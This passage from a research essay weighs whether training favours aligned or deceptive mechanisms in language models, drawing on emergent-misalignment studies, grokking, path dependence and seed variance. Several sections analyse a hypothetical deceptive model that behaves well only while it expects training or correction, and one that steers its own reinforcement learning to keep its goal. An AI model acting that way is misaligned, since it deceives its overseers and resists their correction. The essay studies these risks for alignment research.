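In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions by varying the learning rate schedule on one narrow training task. They found no strong runs that were better aligned on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. This doesn't rule out such solutions, but it is consistent with narrow solutions being hard to reach through ordinary training.

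At the same norm, the general solution also changed the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow solution did. This suggests that pretraining had already given the model a strong representation of misalignment, which a small addition could activate. That would fit the earlier formula, in which using a strongly represented concept takes little norm. However, in slides for a 2025 talk of the same title, Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no pretraining experiments, that their measures lack strong theoretical grounding, and that they haven't tested whether those measures can predict how models generalise.

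The norms in these experiments are those of the additions, not of the whole network. A small change to a network doesn't always give it a small norm. Changing a weight from 3 to 2 and changing it back are both changes with a norm of 1, but the second makes the weight larger. Ordinary weight decay on all the weights pulls them towards zero, not towards their values before the latest round of training.

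### The cost of a gate that misfires

A narrow solution has to behave differently on medical and non-medical questions, so it needs a gate that distinguishes them. Edward Turner, one of the team, suggested that errors in this gate could explain why the general solution fits better. If the gate misclassifies a medical question, the model gives good advice where the training data contain bad advice, and the loss can be very high. The general solution has no gate, so it avoids these errors.

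A few errors can be expensive because cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model without a gate always gives the training answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. A model with a gate gives it 0.9 when the gate works, for a loss of 0.11, but only 0.001 when the gate misfires, for a loss of 6.9. The gated model is better on most examples, but its average loss is higher if the gate misfires on more than about 1.7 per cent of them. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

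Real gates may not misfire this often. Language models are good at recognising medical questions, and a gate could treat every doubtful case as medical. The bad-advice examples would reveal only medical questions that the gate missed, so an overly broad gate would not increase the loss on them. The penalty on other subjects would limit how broad the gate could be.

A gate might also need extra norm, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the narrow solution was less efficient even when training added only a steering vector, with no new gate. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the question, so it can't detect whether the subject is medicine. The later layers of the original model must have responded to it differently in medical conversations. The narrow vector may have activated something that the model represented less strongly than general misalignment.

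### Behaving well only in training

A deceptive mechanism also follows a conditional policy, since its behaviour depends on whether it expects correction. In both cases the condition always holds in the data, because all the bad advice was medical and all training examples come from training. A policy that ignores the condition therefore fits at least as well as one that checks it. If training favours the policy without the condition, as it did with bad advice, it should favour the aligned mechanism. A deceptive mechanism would also have a high loss whenever it wrongly concluded that training was over and misbehaved.

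A deceptive mechanism that waited for overwhelming evidence might rarely make that mistake. In the numerical example, a gate that misfired once in 10,000 cases would raise the average loss by only about 0.0007. If the deceptive mechanism were otherwise as accurate as the aligned one, this extra loss would still put it at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage would take a long time to matter.

The condition might also be part of a personality the model already represents. Pretraining text includes many characters who behave well only while someone is watching, and a model might represent such a character as a single concept. Training could then strengthen the whole concept without building a gate for its two kinds of behaviour. Turner found a comment about personalities in chat models reasonable, and said the team had been thinking similarly about "core concepts" that a model already has.

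But the helpful assistant is also a personality that a chat model already has, and it always behaves well. Whether the deceptive or the aligned personality needs less parameter norm would depend on how strongly the model represents each one. The advantage could change with the pretraining data, even if the intended goal and the later training stayed the same.

A deceptive planner doesn't need a stored rule about training either. If it has a long-term goal and understands its situation, its ordinary planning can produce good behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. The experiment with bad advice doesn't test this, because neither solution required planning.

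### How robust emergent misalignment is

Two 2026 studies raise doubts about how general the phenomenon is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter chat model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse this, and the model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

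Most of that apparent recovery came from the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They also failed to find the consistent change inside the adapters that earlier researchers had reported at the onset of misalignment. They didn't compare the norms of broad and narrow solutions, so their results don't contradict that part of Soligo and colleagues' work. But the results show that features of the data unrelated to its moral content can strongly affect these experiments.

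The other study found that misalignment is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the average training question in the activations of the original model. In 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers was −0.73. (A correlation of −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased.)

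Changing the format of the training data also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

These models misbehaved less as questions became less like their training data, but a policy that misbehaves unconditionally should do so about equally on all questions. Training may have produced something between the narrow and the fully general solution, with a condition much broader than "if the question is medical".

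There may also be more than one general solution. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad data shared nearly the same direction of misalignment in their activations. Li and colleagues later found high similarity between models trained on medical and financial advice, but almost none between models trained on medical advice and insecure code. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. Comparing norms might therefore give a different result for code than for medical advice.

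Li and colleagues also argue against the idea that these models adopt an evil personality. When they instructed the original models to act evil, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data averaged close to zero. But the correlation varied widely between models. It was 0.69 in one and −0.66 in another, where it was about as strong as after training on insecure code. Instructions in a prompt may also activate a personality differently from a change in the weights. Their evidence weakens the personality explanation but doesn't exclude it.

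Part of the dispute is about definitions. Soligo told an earlier sceptic that whether emergent misalignment exists seems to depend on what "broad" and "emergent" mean. Her team counts subjects such as medicine as separate domains, so by its definition a model has generalised broadly if it goes from recommending the wrong vitamin to giving harmful answers outside medicine. Li and colleagues can accept that the behaviour spreads this far and still show that the spread depends on how similar the questions are.

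Even if the efficiency result holds up, it compares broad and narrow solutions, not aligned and deceptive ones. The bad behaviour in these experiments was open, and the models were trained to produce it. A researcher could distinguish the two solutions by asking a question unrelated to medicine. Neither solution needed a long-term goal, a model of the training process or an expectation that correction would end. In the slides for the talk, Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive".

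It is also unclear whether a preference for broad solutions would favour the aligned or the deceptive mechanism. An aligned mechanism behaves as intended in every situation, so its behaviour is broader. A deceptive mechanism changes its behaviour between situations but keeps the same goal, which may be just as broad. Which one is favoured depends on whether training more easily strengthens a general way of behaving or a general goal.

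## Whether efficiency or the order of learning decides

Even if weight decay favours one of the two mechanisms, training may end before it has much effect, and the network would then keep whichever mechanism it learned first. How likely this is depends on path dependence, which is how much the final network depends on the order and details of its training. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, worked out what high or low path dependence would mean for alignment but were mostly agnostic about which is true.

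### High and low path dependence

When path dependence is high, small changes to training can produce networks that generalise very differently. Circuits learned early survive, so you can get a good idea of the final network by inspecting it halfway through training. When path dependence is low, similar training runs produce much the same network, even if its parts form in a different order. Late circuits often replace early ones, so the network halfway through training can be a poor guide to the final one.

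Hebbar and Hubinger illustrate this with diagrams of imaginary training runs. In the simplest one, a network can learn features A and B in either order and end up the same. In another, A makes it easier to learn C, B makes it easier to learn D, and a network can't have both C and D. Whichever of A and B comes first determines whether the network learns C or D. A switch from C to D, like the one in grokking, might be possible, but training stops before it happens. If C were an aligned mechanism and D a deceptive one, developers could find out before training ended which one they were getting.

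In a third diagram, the network also seems to settle on C or D, but then a new component, E, forms and destroys both. Any safety that depended on C is lost, after seeming stable for most of training. According to the post, general reasoning circuitry might do this, since it could develop late and handle more cases per parameter than the circuits it replaces. This is an efficiency argument, but it is based on the number of parameters rather than their norm.

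A network that keeps C may differ from one that loses it to a more efficient rival only in how long it was trained. In the toy model, the rival eventually replaces C unless the barrier at zero weight stops the rival from growing.

Path dependence combines two things that researchers can measure separately: how well a half-trained network predicts the final one, and how well one run predicts another. Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether networks that score high on one measure score low on the other, but leave the question open. A reader of their post doubted that one answer would hold for most kinds of training, and added that low path dependence is hard to prove because it requires showing that two networks are equivalent on nearly all inputs.

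### Grokking as evidence for convergence

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the network ends with exactly the right algorithm whatever it did early in training. Hubinger also cites research that compared gradient descent with picking weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities. As evidence for high path dependence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after further training on the same data.

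Hubinger expects deception whether path dependence is low or high. If it is low, he expects training to find the simplest solution, which he thinks is deceptive when the intended goal is complicated. If it is high, he expects deception because training can reach it through a short series of changes, each of which quickly improves performance.

The grokking experiments are mixed evidence for convergence. Networks that grok modular addition learn the same kind of algorithm, but their random starting weights affect which frequencies they use and probably how efficient they are. Varma and colleagues leave open how starting weights and efficiency together determine the circuit. The critical dataset size also depended on the starting point, and was lower for networks that had already generalised than for networks trained from scratch.

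Which solution a network ends up with also depends on how long it trains. If Power and colleagues had stopped their division run after 10,000 steps, they would have had a memorising network instead of one that generalised.

Agreement between runs doesn't show whether learning speed or efficiency decided the outcome. If every network memorises first, a hundred networks stopped at step 10,000, before any has generalised, will all be memorisers. Their agreement would look like strong evidence for convergence, even though they had only reached the solution that was faster to learn. Similarly, if every training run produced an aligned system, that alone wouldn't show that the aligned mechanism was more efficient or would survive longer training.

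Near the critical dataset size, neither kind of prediction works well. Varma and colleagues' network trained on 1,532 examples stayed at middling accuracy for ten million passes, and anyone who examined it during that time would probably have mistaken its mixture of circuits for its final state. Other runs would also have been a poor guide, because their results varied so much.

### Differences between runs of language models

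Language models trained from different random seeds have similar overall abilities but often differ on individual questions. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was ordered and divided up. At each size, the runs had similar accuracy on standard tests, except for two 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training.

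The models agreed only moderately on which answers to give. At the end of training, their Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four options, a kappa of 0.5 means choosing the same answer about five times in eight, if each model uses the options equally often. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000 of 143,000.

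*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of some of the same models. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context, they became much less alike, though all of them were getting better at prediction. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest didn't.

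Size has a similar effect on when models learn particular abilities. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ten models of each size could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to, and the others learned at very different times. All ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

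Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs can split into two groups. They took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last layers with random weights in 80 different ways, and trained each version on news text mixed with 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. Some versions scored near zero because they didn't give answers in the right format, while the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached at least about that level every time. However, the larger model was trained for five passes through the data and the smaller for two, which might explain part of the difference.

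An ability like this lowers the training loss, so gradient descent pushes every run towards it. This pressure does not favour either an aligned or a deceptive mechanism when both fit the training data equally well. Larger models might therefore have the same abilities but still behave well for different reasons.

In another experiment, which is closer to a tie, Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the networks again formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. Larger networks were more likely to succeed. Size can therefore favour one solution even when the training data don't require it, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would favour an aligned or a deceptive one.

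Safety-related behaviour can also vary between runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the particular pretraining run affects which harmful requests a model refuses more than the pretraining data does, though the data strongly affect how often it refuses. These differences can coexist with similar internal structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in small language models trained from four seeds.

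Controlled experiments have found both high and low path dependence. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain networks, when two circuits were evenly matched, the seed determined which one formed early. Soligo and colleagues' models, by contrast, returned to the general solution when ordinary training resumed. None of these studies measured whether a model had an aligned or a deceptive goal.

### Which mechanism would come first

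A model seems likely to learn a deceptive mechanism late in training, because the mechanism depends on both a long-term goal and an understanding of the training process. An aligned mechanism requires only that the model represent the intended goal and act on it.

Hubinger nevertheless thinks the aligned mechanism is unlikely to be complete before the network understands its training. He assumes a network starts with proxies, rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right instead of seeking the coin in his game example. If training perfected these proxies early enough, the network would be aligned and stay that way, because becoming deceptive couldn't improve its performance. But once a proxy is nearly right, improving it further brings little benefit. Gradient descent would therefore also improve the network's knowledge of the world, which would eventually include knowledge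 of its own training.

At that point the network contains more information about the intended goal than its proxies reflect. Gradient descent could produce an aligned mechanism by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that information, but the pointer has to be exactly right. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. If that is a person, the duckling keeps following the person even after it has learned which animal is its mother.

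Gradient descent could instead turn a proxy into a long-term goal. The network would then use all its information about what training rewards, because doing well in training would help it achieve that goal later. Hubinger thinks this change would be smaller than correcting the pointer and would improve performance faster.

Another argument is that the aligned mechanism would come first. Developers usually pretrain language models on large amounts of text and only later train them to follow instructions. Pretraining teaches the models what instructions and ethical norms are, probably before they have any long-term goals. The later training only has to connect their behaviour to concepts they already have. As long as a model has no long-term goal, it has no reason to hide its proxies, so each training example where a proxy leads to the wrong behaviour corrects that proxy.

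On this view, gradient descent also puts little pressure on a model to develop the parts of a deceptive mechanism, because neither a long-term goal nor knowledge of training leads to deception without the other. Making a goal slightly longer-term doesn't lead to deception either if most of training is still to come, because the model would gain too little by waiting.

This resembles the earlier model in which a circuit's strength is a product of factors. Two factors that both started at 0.005 took 5.3 units of time to reach 1, but if other tasks have already brought one factor to 1, the other takes only about 1 unit. The parts of a deceptive mechanism could also have other uses. Predicting text about machine learning requires knowing how training works, though Hubinger notes that a model can know this without realising that it is in training. Developers may also deliberately train systems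 to pursue long-term goals.

A mechanism can appear suddenly once its last part develops. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from a language model that had just acquired an ability into an earlier version of the same model. The earlier version gained most of that ability, because the other parts it needed were already there. A deceptive mechanism could likewise appear late but quickly if planning and knowledge of training had already developed for other purposes.

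The distinction between pretraining and later training may also matter less than the argument for alignment assumes. Predicting pretraining text and predicting later training text are similar goals, so a model with the first goal could easily move to the second. A model that is deceptive after later training might then have been deceptive before that training began. The case for alignment would depend on whether deception can arise during pretraining, where long-term goals seem hardest to explain.

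Suppose the aligned mechanism is learned first and fits the training data perfectly. If a deceptive mechanism needs just as much parameter norm, it has no advantage that would let it replace the aligned one. If it needs less norm, it can still replace the aligned one, but this may take a very long time.

We can estimate the delay using the settings of Varma and colleagues' simulation, with κ set to 2. If the established mechanism has a norm of 1.05 and its rival a norm of 1, the rival takes about 2.3 million steps to reach a weight of 1 from the simulation's slow start. With norms of 2 and 1, it takes about 80,000 steps. For comparison, the runs in *PolyPythias* lasted 143,000 steps. These estimates aren't forecasts for language models, because the simulation's settings don't carry over to them, but they show how a slightly more efficient mechanism could fail to displace one learned earlier,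 even in a long run.

The same delay would protect a deceptive mechanism that the network learned first. Hubinger adds that once a network behaves well only as a means to some other goal, changing that goal no longer affects its training performance. Only regularisation, such as weight decay, would still act on the goal, and it might replace it with one that needs a smaller weight norm, though not necessarily the intended one.

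### Grokking and the training of current models

Grokking experiments typically use a few thousand examples and repeat them thousands or millions of times. Varma and colleagues used the entire training set at every step and usually set weight decay to 1. Language models see far more data and repeat it much less. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most large language models before 2024 went through their training text only once, and that a common rule now limits repetition to about four passes. It also reports that OLMo 3's developers allowed four to seven passes for some kinds of text, and that Phi-4's developers found benefits from up to 12 passes over synthetic data.

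However, counting passes exaggerates the difference. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, each pass is a single step, so 10,000 passes are only 10,000 steps, compared with 143,000 in *PolyPythias*. The effect of weight decay depends on how much it shrinks the weights over the whole run. In the usual implementation, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. This fraction was 0.001 in these grokking experiments. In the run described earlier, test loss began to fall around step 3,500, when the fractions added up to 3.5.

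Suppose a language model has a weight decay of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0002, which are plausible values. At each step, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the product of weight decay and learning rate, and over 143,000 steps these fractions add up to about 2.9. Weight decay could therefore act on a language model for effectively about as long as on a network that groks. Kim's formula for the grokking delay supports this way of counting, since the delay it predicts is inversely proportional to the same product.

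A more important difference is which circuits compete. When nearly every training step uses new text, memorising old examples does little to reduce the loss on later ones. An aligned and a deceptive mechanism would both do well on new text, so training on each example only once wouldn't favour either one.

The loss of a language model also stays well above zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the network's weights, including those the two mechanisms share, to improve its other abilities. These changes could easily outweigh the pressure from a difference of a few per cent in norm.

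More repetition doesn't reliably lead to late generalisation in language models. Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on the same mathematical text many times, mixed with different amounts of web text. Its accuracy on new mathematics problems rose and then fell, peaking after about 30 passes with very little web text and about 175 with more. This is the reverse of what happens in grokking, though accuracy might have recovered with still more training.

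Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its own behaviour, changes the balance of forces in another way. Let *p* be the probability that the system gives the rewarded answer. Cross-entropy pushes that answer's logit up at a rate of 1 − *p*, while maximising the average reward pushes it up at a rate of

$$p(1-p)$$

When *p* is 0.99, both rates are about 0.01, so late in training weight decay faces nearly the same opposing force with either objective. When *p* is 0.01, the rate is 0.99 for cross-entropy but only about 0.01 for reward. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens what a system already does, and a mechanism that rarely controls behaviour has little chance to grow. The order of learning should then matter more, at least in this simple form of reinforcement learning. Varma and colleagues tested only networks trained on fixed answers.

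### A system that affects its own training

A memorising circuit can't influence which examples come next. In reinforcement learning, though, training can reward only behaviour that the system has tried. A system that understood this might in theory behave in ways that led training to strengthen its current goal, or at least leave it unchanged. A deceptive mechanism could then outlast a more efficient aligned one. The toy model can't represent this, because its training data are fixed. Such influence would also make the order of learning matter more, since only a mechanism that already controls behaviour could exert it.

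There are several reasons to doubt that a system could do this. Weight decay shrinks the weights whatever the system does. The system would also have to predict how its behaviour would change its own weights, which is hard even for researchers who can examine them directly. If its chosen behaviour earned less reward than the alternatives it tried, training would tend to weaken that behaviour. And during pretraining on existing text, a model's answers don't affect which text comes next.

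An audience member asked Hubinger about online learning, in which training continues while a system is in use and the system may be able to influence its future training. He replied that his argument hardly changes, because he would treat everything as training until the system could do something catastrophic before anyone could correct it. This definition leaves open how far a system could steer its own training before that point.
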